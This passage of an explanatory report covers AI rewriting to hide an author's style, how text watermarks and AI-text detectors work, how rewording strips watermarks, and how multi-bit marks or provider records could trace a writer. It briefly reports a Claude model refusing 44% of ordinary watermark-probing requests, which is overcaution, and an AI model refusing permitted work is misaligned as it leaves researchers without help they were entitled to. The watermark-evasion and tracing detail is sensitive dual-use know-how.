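*S* is similarity in meaning and *A* is attribution F1, before (*o*) and after (*p*) rewriting. The style profile scores 0.70 − 26.0/66.5 = 0.31, and the plain paraphrase 0.75 − 36.6/66.5 = 0.20. Under this formula, a tenth less attribution makes up for losing a tenth of the meaning. That may suit someone preparing a dataset, but a whistleblower needs an accusation to stay accurate. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, an article on "human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". The new phrase is still on the subject and would probably get a decent similarity score, but it no longer makes the writer's point.

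The scores also depend on what the attacker knows. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) distinguishes a static attacker, who trains a classifier on people's original writing, from an adaptive one, who first puts that writing through the same rewriting process and so can learn what each person's rewritten work looks like. Khan and colleagues tested both on reviews by nine people. Rewriting cut the static attacker's F1 from 77 to 21, but the adaptive attacker reached 35.

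The ministry could also put the memos of all 50 suspects through a popular model and compare the results with the published account. It would have to guess the model and the instructions, but it could try several of each.

### Writing as someone else

An author can also try to hide by having the model write as a different person. In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) had a local model invent a persona with a random age, gender, education and nationality, and rewrite a text in that persona's voice. Dilworth tested this method, round-trip translation and line-by-line paraphrasing, alone and in combination, on Eric Hughes's essay *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. A stylometry program compared the seven resulting versions with eight texts by three authors and attributed all seven to Hughes.

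This test was very small and unusually hard, because the eight texts included the original essay. The persona version was at a distance of 1.05 from that original. The next closest texts were another by Hughes at 1.31 and one by Timothy May at 1.32. Without the original, the program would have had almost no basis for choosing between the two men, so the persona may have disguised Hughes better than the headline result suggests. Translation and paraphrasing alone left the text much closer to Hughes's other work than to May's.

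The program named the wrong author only when Dilworth inserted invisible characters and replaced letters with look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "о" for a Latin "o". This stopped the program from recognising common words but left the wording unchanged. As Dilworth acknowledges, software can remove the characters, some fonts reveal them, and they leave a trace that could attract attention. Retyping the text would also remove them.

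A model could also imitate a real person's writing, for example to frame a colleague. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested this with emails, text messages and tweets. They gave GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text in that style. Six verification methods, which test whether two texts have the same author, rejected most of the imitations when comparing them with the person's real writing. Giving GPT-4o elaborate instructions worked no better than giving it a single sentence.

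Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts actually written by someone else. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because GPT-4o used a wider range of words than the people it was imitating. A person's repetitions are part of what identifies their writing.

This result makes it less likely that someone could frame a colleague with a simple prompt, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate people better. The result also doesn't show that the methods could have identified the person who wrote the source text, since Zeng and Nini didn't test that. An account might still hide the official's identity even if it doesn't pass as a colleague's work.

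### Rewriting against frontier models

The attackers in most of these studies are classifiers trained to recognise a fixed list of people. Desai and colleagues tested rewriting against models that name an author from memory. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style less identifiable while preserving the content and meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author of the original and of each rewrite. The "after" columns give the average for the two rewrites.

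| Texts | Number tested | Opus 5.5 before | Opus 5.5 after | Argon before | Argon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | 398 | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 1,236–1,253 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Public journal reviews | 672–702 | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 199 | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
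| Papers on language technology (any co-author counts) | 118–120 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Rewriting lowered accuracy in every row, but by very different amounts. Accuracy fell most for the reviews in the first row, but these came from only six people, so the result might not hold for others. It fell least for papers and stories. This makes sense if the models identify a paper's author partly by its methods and the work it cites, and a story's author partly by its plot and themes, since Argon had instructions to keep these.

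Well-known writers usually remained identifiable after rewriting. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the writers of 34 of the stories. It correctly named the writer of 32 of these before rewriting and of 27.5, on average, afterwards.

The figures probably understate the present danger. Claude Fable 5.2 did not judge the rewrites, though it did better on unaltered texts than the two models that judged them. Those two received the same prompt as for the originals, but a determined attacker could tell the model that the style was disguised and ask it to concentrate on the ideas. On the other hand, Argon worked from one general instruction and had no profile of the writer's habits to avoid. Desai and colleagues didn't test whether a more targeted rewrite would protect people better.

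In another of their results, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 45% of public reviews that a detector labelled human, 24% of those labelled mixed and 3.5% of those labelled AI. Letting a model do more of the writing may therefore hide the author better, but it also makes the text more obviously machine-written. However, these were different reviews by different people, and reviewers who let a model do most of the writing may also have let it supply the opinions, whereas the official has to supply her own evidence.

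### Several texts under one name

Rewriting that hides the author of one text can fail when an attacker has many texts from the same account. Each rewritten text may keep only a faint trace of its author, mixed with a lot of random variation. When the attacker pools the texts, the random variation tends to average out and the trace remains.

In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) measured this with posts about financial hardship by 250 Reddit users. They split each user's posts into two bundles and rewrote both. The attacker took one bundle and ranked all 250 users by how well their other bundle matched it. The table shows how often the right user ranked in the top eight, which would happen 3.2% of the time by chance. KiP is an earlier system that trains a model to hide an author's style. The last column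 shows Ma and colleagues' own method, using the model Phi-4.

| Posts in each bundle | Unaltered | KiP | JAMDEC | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 17.6% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 63.6% | 27.2% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 86.4% | 41.6% | 31.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 97.8% | 74.8% | 60.7% |

With one post in each bundle, the best method left the attacker doing little better than guessing. With 16, the attacker still ranked the right user in the top eight most of the time against the same method, and KiP had almost no effect.

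Ma and colleagues' method does better than the others because it considers a user's posts together. It first summarises each post and has a model write four new versions from the summary, then discards the two closest in style to the original. It chooses between the remaining versions by giving each a score, where lower is better:

score = 0.6 × (similarity to the same user's other bundle) − 0.4 × (similarity to the closest bundles by other users)

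The method therefore picks versions that make a user's two bundles look less alike and more like other people's. Without this selection step, users were easier to link, while meaning and fluency stayed about the same.

This test measures whether an attacker can connect two sets of disguised posts, such as those of one person using two pen names. It doesn't measure whether the attacker can connect the posts to writing under the person's real name. Ma and colleagues came closer to testing that, using articles and tweets by 500 journalists. They rewrote either the articles or the tweets and had the attacker compare them with the journalists' original writing of the other kind. The attacker ranked the right journalist among its top eight candidates 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. Some of that protection probably came from the difference between articles and tweets rather than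 from the rewriting.

Making a writer resemble other people can put those people at risk. Ma and colleagues warn that their method may increase the chance of an attacker blaming someone with a similar style, and they advise extra safeguards when the surrounding group is small or sensitive. In a ministry with 50 suspects, the official's disguise could lead an attacker to blame the colleague who writes most like her rewritten account.

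Pooling is the main weakness of rewriting for a pseudonymous dissident, because an attacker can use the pen name to identify which texts to pool. The official is safer from pooling if she publishes only one account.

### What the official's account still reveals

Even if rewriting removed every trace of the official's style, it would leave her facts, her opinions about them and usually the order in which she presents them. Suppose her draft contains this sentence:

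> But the minister's office, which had the audit by 3 March, told us to release the money anyway.

A model might turn it into this:

> Although the minister's office had received the audit by 3 March, it instructed us to release the funds.

The rewrite removes the "but" and the "which" that helped identify her in the earlier example. The new sentence still shows that the writer knew when the audit arrived and was among the people who received the instruction. If only six of the 50 suspects fit that description, the ministry can rule out the other 44 without analysing her style.

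Removing names would not solve this. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal identifiers failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts. Removing identifiers also does little to hide an author's style. In *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), masking 19% of the words and symbols in a set of texts reduced stylometric attribution by only 19%. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that blacking out details can also draw attention to a document. Replacing a detail with something vaguer but still true, such as "in early spring" for "by 3 March", is less conspicuous.

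How much the official gains from disguising her style, compared with removing the detail, depends on the numbers. The Enron test suggested that a stylistic match might make her 16 times as likely to be the author relative to each colleague. Assume that rewriting reduces this factor to 3, a figure invented for the example. If all the remaining suspects are otherwise equally likely, the probability that the ministry would assign to her is:

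| | Details fit 6 people | Details fit all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own style (factor of 16) | 76% | 25% |
| Rewritten (factor of 3) | 38% | 6% |

In this example, removing the revealing details from her account protects her more than rewriting it to disguise her style. Doing both lowers the probability to 6%, not far above the 2% she started with.

The probability that she is the author would rise if she kept publishing. If four rewritten accounts each gave an independent factor of 3, the combined factor would be 81, and the probability would be 62% even if the details fitted all 50 people. Texts by one person are not fully independent, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

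However, she may not be willing to lose the date, because it shows that the minister's office had the audit before it released the money. Without the date, the office could claim that it didn't know. She could give the exact date privately to a journalist who can check it, and publish only the vaguer version. That would keep the exact date from the ministry, but she would have to trust the journalist, and readers would have to take the journalist's word for it.

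## How do watermarks and AI-text detectors work, and how often do they err?

Watermark tests and AI-text detectors both check whether a model wrote a text, but they err in different ways. A watermark test with a strict threshold almost never flags unwatermarked text, but it misses many watermarked texts that are short or have been reworded. The best detectors now almost never flag English prose that a person wrote unaided. They do worse on a person's account that a model has reworded, which is what the official would publish. They misclassify the model's wording as human about a fifth of the time.

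### The green-list watermark

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a watermark that is detected by counting tokens. Before the model picks each token, software seeds a random-number generator with the previous token and a secret key, then uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then makes the green tokens more likely. The lists depend only on the key and the text, so someone with the key can later rebuild them without access to the model and count the green tokens.

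In the crudest form, the model may never use a red token. That leaves an unmistakable pattern, but it also stops the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" lands on the red list. A softer form adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token before the software turns scores into probabilities. This multiplies the weight of each green token by *e*^δ. If *G* is the total probability of all the green tokens beforehand, a token with probability *p* ends up with:

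green token: (*e*^δ × *p*) / (*e*^δ × *G* + 1 − *G*)

red token: *p* / (*e*^δ × *G* + 1 − *G*)

In the earlier example, "The minister resigned on", the model might continue with "Monday" (30%) or "Friday" (25%). Suppose that "Friday" is green, "Monday" is red and the green tokens have half the total probability. With δ = 2, *e*^δ is about 7.4, so "Friday" rises to 44% and "Monday" falls to 7%. The effect is much smaller when the next word is nearly certain. If "Obama" is red and has a 99% probability, its probability falls only to 93%.

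To test a text, start from the assumption that its writer knew nothing about the lists. Each token is then green with probability γ, the green share of the vocabulary, as if the writer had tossed a weighted coin. In *T* tokens the expected number of green ones is γ*T*, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1 − γ)). The z-score measures how far the actual count, *g*, exceeds that expectation:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

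If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A count of 140 gives a z-score of about 5.7, which roughly one in 100 million unmarked texts would reach by chance. If someone rewords part of the text and the count drops to 120, the z-score falls to about 2.8, which about one in 400 unmarked texts would reach.

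Whether 120 green tokens count as a detection depends on the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text only when *z* is above 4, which wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. That threshold would not flag this text. A tester who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can lower the threshold to about 2.3, which would flag it. For a given share of green tokens, *z* grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text of 800 tokens that is also 60% green scores 5.7 and is flagged even at the stricter threshold.

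Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried this on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small language model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the strict test detected 98.4% of them. The misses were mostly passages with little choice of wording, including some that repeated human text the model had memorized.

The coin-toss assumption fails for repetitive writing. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes "Barack Obama" 30 times gets 30 green tokens from one toss. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once fixes this.

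### Keyed sampling and tournaments

The green list changes the model's word choices. Suppose a model would choose one word 80% of the time and another 20% without the watermark, and exactly one of them is green at each step. With δ = 2, the model chooses the likelier word 97% of the time when it is green and 35% when it is red. If that word is green half the time, the model chooses it 66% of the time overall instead of 80%.

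Later methods avoid this by leaving the probabilities unchanged and replacing only the source of the randomness. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 post by the French AI company Mistral, explains the idea with coins. Someone uses a secret number to generate a series of heads and tails that looks like fair tosses to everyone else. A person with the number can regenerate the series and check for a match. An ordinary coin would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 tosses in a row.

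Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, sketched a text watermark of this kind while at OpenAI in 2022, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog. At each step, the key and the preceding tokens produce a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token *i*. The software then outputs the token with the largest value of:

*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the model's own probability for that token. Suppose the model gives "grey" 60% and "overcast" 40%, and the key produces 0.5 for "grey" and 0.8 for "overcast". Then "grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and "overcast" scores 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.57, so the software writes "overcast".

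Averaged over keys, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it, so "grey" is chosen 60% of the time. This is because the token with the largest *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ) also has the smallest −ln(*r*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ, which behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate *p*ᵢ. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. The rates here add up to 1, so that probability is *p*ᵢ itself.

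Detectors look for the watermark in the numbers assigned to the chosen tokens. These numbers average 0.5 in a person's text, because the person wrote without knowing them, and run higher in watermarked text. When two tokens were equally likely, for instance, the chosen token's number averages two thirds. When only one token was possible, its number had no influence on the choice, so the average stays at 0.5.

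As a side effect, the key and the preceding tokens completely determine the next token, so a model given the same prompt twice can repeat its answer. Mistral's method reduces this repetition by choosing at random among several hidden sets of keys for each request.

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking method, chooses each token by tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's distribution, so a likely token may appear more than once, and pairs them off. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score, here 0 or 1. The higher score in each pair advances, and the software breaks ties at random. The winner goes into the text. To detect the watermark, someone with the key checks whether the text's tokens have unusually high scores.

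A single round with two entrants shows why the average doesn't change. With "grey" at 60% and "overcast" at 40%, both entrants are "overcast" 16% of the time, and they are one of each 48% of the time. If the key scores "overcast" higher, that word wins every mixed pairing and appears 64% of the time. If the key scores "grey" higher, "overcast" appears only 16% of the time. If the key gives both words the same score, which happens for half of all keys, the rate stays at 40%. The average over all keys is exactly 40%. The winner can enter another round with the same guarantee, so the software can add rounds to strengthen the signal.

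The guarantee holds only on average over keys. A provider uses particular keys, which favour particular words in any given context. If the same few tokens came up repeatedly, the reader might see the same word follow them each time. SynthID-Text therefore leaves later occurrences of a repeated context unmarked (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*).

In October 2026 OpenAI introduced textGrain, a watermarking method that limits how much of the model's randomness the key can replace. Some randomness remains even when the key and context are fixed, so the same prompt can still lead to different answers. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) proved that this design can make the watermark harder to detect than Aaronson's. They consider a text of *n* tokens in which a fraction of only about *n*^(−*p*) still carries the mark after editing,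 and the model's uncertainty about each token is about *n*^(−*q*). For very long texts, a tester can detect textGrain in its basic form only if *p* + *q* < 1/2. For Aaronson's method the condition is 2*p* + *q* < 1, which is easier to meet whenever *q* is above zero.

For a text of 10,000 tokens in which the model's top choice has an 84% probability at each step (an uncertainty of 16%), the formulas suggest that detection requires roughly 6% of tokens to still be marked with textGrain and 2.5% with Aaronson's method. The formulas ignore constant factors, so the actual limits could be quite different, but heavily edited text is harder to trace with textGrain.

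### Which products mark their text

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. According to *Introducing SynthID Text*, a post by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Google DeepMind also released the code for other developers that year. Before the release, Google DeepMind tested the method on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

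Anthropic followed in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text that contains no information about the user, the organisation or the chat, although a provider could build a different watermark with a key for each account. European Union law prompted the change, but the watermark applies to Claude's output worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to the EU. New models have had it from launch, and by early December Anthropic had extended it to many older ones, including Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*). On six of those older models, the watermark is unreliable if a developer changes the token sampling settings.

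OpenAI took longer, although Aaronson had worked there. When it surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, nearly 30% said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, according to a news report quoted in *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024). Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued that a watermark from one company would mostly send cheats to its competitors. That argument is weaker when the law requires every provider to use watermarks.

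OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". The company said it would add the textGrain watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in the EU "over the coming weeks". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that developers anywhere could turn the watermark on for some models from that day, and that it is off by default.

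An official who has Claude reword her account gets watermarked text in any country, but one who uses ChatGPT outside the EU doesn't by default. Software adds these watermarks during sampling. They aren't part of the model's weights, so text from a local model has one only if the software running the model adds it.

Few people can run the tests. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, and the detector shows only whether the watermark is present. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for a wider group, including regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. A newspaper could use it to examine a leak. The official's ministry might also get access, depending on whom Anthropic accepts as law enforcement.

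### Short, factual and lightly edited text

Because a watermark needs some choice of wording, Anthropic warns that Claude's is sparser in factual passages and harder to detect in short ones.

Proofreading leaves little trace for the same reason. If a writer asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them for a test to detect it. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word. An exile who writes a statement in English and has Claude correct the use of "a" and "the" may therefore publish text that passes as unmarked, but if the exile writes it in Persian and has Claude translate it, the published text is marked. The test can't show that the ideas are the writer's own in both cases. Anthropic says a detected mark means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but doesn't distinguish writing from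 heavy editing.

The lack of a watermark proves even less about where a text came from. The text may come from a model without a watermark, or from another company's model, which would use a different key and perhaps a different method. It may also be a watermarked text that someone has since edited, translated or combined with other writing.

The table gives some published detection rates. The tests used different models and subjects, so the rows don't show which method is best.

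| Watermark and text | Target false-positive rate | Share of marked texts found |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, 200 tokens of news-like text | 0.003% | 98.4% |
| textGrain, 200 tokens on psychology | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens on psychology | 1% | about 95% |
| Mistral's method, 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91–95% |

OpenAI reports "substantially lower" rates for mathematics. It also says textGrain matched or beat the other methods in its own comparison, including SynthID-Text, while Mistral says its method beat both textGrain and SynthID-Text in a comparison Mistral ran itself.

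Two hundred tokens are about 150 English words, the length of a short statement, so textGrain misses around a fifth of passages that long even before anyone edits them. At a 1% false-positive rate, it also has the base-rate problem described earlier. Checking each text against several companies' watermarks adds more false flags. Five independent tests at 1% each would wrongly flag nearly 5% of unmarked texts.

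### How far rewording weakens the signal

Even light rewording weakens a watermark, and enough of it can remove the watermark entirely. In OpenAI's tests, the detector found the textGrain watermark in 92% of unaltered 400-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered that rate to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. These figures come from *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper.

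The decline is steep partly because each replaced token affects several scores. If a method scores each token using that token and the four before it, replacing 10% of the tokens at scattered positions leaves all five intact at 59% of positions (0.9⁵). Replacing 25% leaves them intact at 24%. The green-list method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues uses only one preceding token, so the same edits would leave 81% and 56% of its scores unaffected. However, shorter contexts repeat more often, and repetition causes false positives on human text.

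A strong watermark in a long text survives much more editing. In the crudest version described by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, every token is green. They calculated that if an editor who knew the lists changed 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way, the text would still have 600 green tokens and a z-score of 6.3. Almost no real editor knows the lists. Raschka, an AI researcher who has written about Claude's watermark, points out that someone who can't see which words carry the signal has to change many of them, which may make the text worse.

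Editing can weaken a watermark, so watermarks are more useful against people who don't edit. A spammer who pastes thousands of long posts straight from a watermarked model is much easier to catch than a propagandist who can pay for editing. A whistleblower who revises a model's version of her text to restore her exact meaning may also weaken the watermark unintentionally, but she can't know by how much.

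### Looking for a watermark without the key

Since the official can't run Anthropic's detector, she might try to infer from the model's behaviour whether it watermarks its text. Desyatirikov tried this with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, using a published test designed for people without the watermark key. The test has the model copy a sentence that ends in a run of digits and then pick one of four words. A watermark should push the choice the same way whenever the digits are the same, even if the rest of the sentence changes.

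The test found no watermark in ten configurations, although Anthropic says the model has one. Experiments on an open model suggested one possible reason. If the software treats the digits in the prompt as a context that has already appeared, it doesn't watermark the repeat, which is the part the test examines. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's software does this.

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble a 40-digit number itself. The final digit shifted Fable 5.1's preference among the four words by as much as 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 on two older Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable 5.1 refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of 59 points. The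 best evidence came later, when Anthropic added watermarks to the two older models and one of them then showed a shift as large as Fable 5.1's, without refusing any requests.

A specialist needs thousands of requests to reach even this uncertain result, so a writer with one draft has to rely on the provider's list of watermarked models.

The watermark's pattern is kept secret because someone who learned it could also imitate it. In a study of marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) includes resistance to forgery in its definition of reliability. A forged watermark could make the official's genuine account look model-written.

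### Detectors that judge the wording

AI-text detectors such as Pangram, a commercial product, don't need a key. A developer collects texts by people and by models, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier learns which features of wording are more common in one group. Anthropic mentions two that readers also notice, the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and heavy use of the word "quietly". The classifier combines many weaker signs.

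Trained detectors work on text from any model that writes like those in their training data, including local models with no watermark. Because nobody can calculate how often human writing will resemble a model's, developers have to measure a detector's error rate on samples, and the result applies only to similar writing. A watermark tester, by contrast, can calculate how often a given score would occur by chance, whoever wrote the text.

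Desai and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison of detectors before testing whether models could name human authors. They asked general-purpose language models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text's prose and, separately, which had supplied its ideas. The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The team was confident that people had written 9,687 of the English texts. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of these as AI-written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one.

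Pangram made no errors in 9,687 texts, so its true false-positive rate for similar writing is probably below about 0.03%. At that rate, a test of 9,900 human texts would produce about three false flags, compared with 99 at a rate of 1%. Newer text may be harder to classify. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though nobody could confirm whether a human or an AI had written them.

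Two members of the team, Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs and John Wieting of Google DeepMind, work for companies whose products were in the test. The data came from public collections, which limits how much these ties could have influenced the results.

Both kinds of detector made more mistakes on documents that a person and a model had both worked on. The table shows the share of documents judged correctly in a smaller sample of 860. The models are six leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

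| Who supplied the ideas and the prose | Models on prose | Pangram 4.1 on prose | Models on ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, person | 99.6–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| AI, person | 96–100% | 96% | 30–98% |
| AI, AI | 96–99% | 96.5% | 89–94% |
| Person, AI | 77–81% | not scored | 96–99% |

The last row describes the official's reworded account. The models mistook such text for human writing in about a fifth of cases. Some of those mistakes are understandable, because Desai and colleagues counted a human text as AI prose if AI had edited it at all. In the lightest edits from one collection, AI had changed a median of only 2% of the words. The team didn't score Pangram on this row because it labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing.

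The final column is more encouraging for her. When a model had only reworded a person's ideas, the detectors nearly always labelled the ideas as human. They also labelled the ideas as AI in about nine in ten of the fully machine-written texts, so they weren't simply answering "human" each time. This could help an editor distinguish a whistleblower who disguised her style from someone who had a model invent the whole story. It wouldn't show that the story was true, since a person can invent one too.

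Results also depend heavily on the model used. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public, wrongly labelled the prose as AI in about 14% of the fully human texts. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% on prose, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. A ministry that used a cheap or outdated model to check its staff's writing would falsely accuse many people.

A good detector can reveal which company's model was involved, as well as whether one was. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each identified the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight. If they are as accurate on reworded accounts, which this experiment didn't test, the ministry could learn whose model the official had used even if the text had no watermark,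 and then use its network logs to narrow the search.

### Second-language writers

Early detectors were badly biased against people writing in a second language. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven of them on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test taken mostly by people who want to study abroad. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

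Many of those detectors treated low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, as a sign of AI writing. Models tend to write this way, but so do people with a limited vocabulary who keep to common words and familiar sentence structures.

That figure doesn't apply to current detectors, which use other features and make far fewer mistakes overall. But the near-zero rate that Desai and colleagues found is for all their English texts together, and a low average can hide a higher rate in a small group. If we assume that second-language writers produced 5% of the 9,687 texts, or about 480, and that none of those were falsely flagged, the true rate for such writers could still be as high as about 0.6%, some 20 times the upper limit for the whole collection. That would still be a great improvement on 2023.

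Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their false-positive figures because they suspected that some were machine translations, so the figures don't show how often detectors wrongly flag human writing in other languages. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's report on textGrain, told 樊 that watermark settings tuned for English can't simply carry over to Chinese.

A watermark test should treat second-language writers more fairly than a detector does, because the key's random scores don't depend on how well someone writes English. Someone who repeats a small stock of phrases is at greater risk of a false positive only if the test counts the repeats. But the test's fairness protects only people who write unaided. If a model has corrected or translated a text and a test flags it, the writer can't dispute the flag as a false positive, even if every fact and opinion in the text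 is the writer's own.

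## Can a watermark or a provider's records lead to a person?

A watermark can lead to the account that produced a text only if the provider designed it to. The provider's records can lead to that account regardless of the watermark, and may also contain the writer's original draft. An employer looking for the source of a leak may need neither, because it can give each employee a slightly different version of a document and see which one leaks.

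### An account number in the wording

The watermarks described so far are zero-bit, meaning they carry no message and show only whether the pattern is present. If a provider uses one shared key for all its users, a test can't show which account generated the text.

A multi-bit watermark carries a message as a string of ones and zeros, and 32 bits are enough to give each of 4.3 billion accounts a different number. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed how to embed a user ID, a time stamp and a model ID without changing the model's average word choices. The time stamp could be as dangerous as the ID, because a ministry with 50 suspects that knew when a text was generated could check which of them had been using the service at that moment.

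*HiMark* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tournament in SynthID-Text, the method that Claude's watermark is based on, to embed a message of several bits. At each step, the key and the preceding tokens determine which bit of the message the next token carries. They also assign every candidate token a 0 or a 1 in each round of the tournament, and candidates whose value matches the message bit advance. Someone with the key can later work out which bit each token carried and count that bit's votes for 0 and 1.

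Long messages need long texts because each bit gets only a share of the tokens. For a message of *L* bits, Zhu and colleagues calculate that every bit will get at least one token, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of tokens *n* satisfies:

*n* ≥ *L* × ln(*L*/δ)

For 32 bits and a 99% probability, that is 258 tokens, or about 190 English words. A single token is weak evidence for a bit.

A single wrong bit also turns one account number into another. HiMark's accuracy was 97.3% with 32-bit messages in 300-token texts, which appears to be the share of individual bits it read correctly. If so, and if errors are independent, it would read all 32 bits correctly only about 42% of the time (0.973³²).

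In *WeaveMark*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by adding redundant bits that let the decoder correct some of its errors. They also measured how often the decoder recovers the whole message correctly, which is what matters for tracing. The table shows their results for 200-token texts.

| Change to the text | 16-bit message | 32-bit message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 89.8% |
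| 10% of tokens replaced with synonyms | 86.0% | 32.1% |
| 20% replaced | 44.2% | 2.7% |
| 30% replaced | 7.1% | 0% |
| Paraphrased by software | 49.0% | not tested |

Sixteen bits can distinguish only 65,536 accounts, which would be enough for an organisation's internal AI service but not for a popular chatbot. For a public service that needs 32 bits, replacing one token in five almost always prevents the decoder from recovering the full account number.

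That is less reassuring for someone with few fellow suspects. Zhu and colleagues report 90% bit accuracy for 32-bit messages after paraphrasing. At that rate, assuming independent errors, the decoder would read the whole account number correctly only about 3% of the time. But the decoded number would still match the official's account number in about 29 of its 32 bits, while an unrelated account number would match in about 16. Only about one unrelated number in 1,000 would match in 25 bits or more. The ministry could therefore still pick her out of 50 suspects using a reading too damaged to find one account among billions. It would need the provider's help to get the decoded message and the suspects' account numbers.

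A damaged message can also point to the wrong person. If a provider had a billion accounts, numbered at random within the 32-bit range, a wrongly decoded number would belong to a real customer almost a quarter of the time. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which presents another multi-bit method, advises against using a watermark as the only evidence when the stakes are high. It also recommends anonymising or encrypting the messages. Encryption would stop outsiders from reading the account number, but the provider could still read it, and a court with jurisdiction over the provider could order it to disclose the number.

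### A separate key for each account

A provider can also trace accounts without embedding a message, by giving each account its own key. To find the source of a text, it tests the text with every key to see which one matches. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, point out that this would be too slow for routine use on a large service. ChatGPT, for example, reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time.

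Testing so many keys also produces chance matches. In the earlier green-list example, only about one unmarked text in 100 million would have at least 140 green tokens out of 200. With 180 million keys, a text would match one or two innocent accounts by chance.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the long search by encoding account numbers with a small set of keys. Each bit of the number has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and the software marks a user's text with the keys that match the bits of that user's number. A 32-bit number needs only 64 keys. Tracing still takes more text than detection, so a short passage may be enough to detect that a model was involved but not to identify the account.

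A ministry with 50 suspects would need only 50 tests if it could obtain their keys. But if each test had a 1% false-positive rate and the errors were independent, a text that none of the 50 had generated would match at least one of them 39% of the time.

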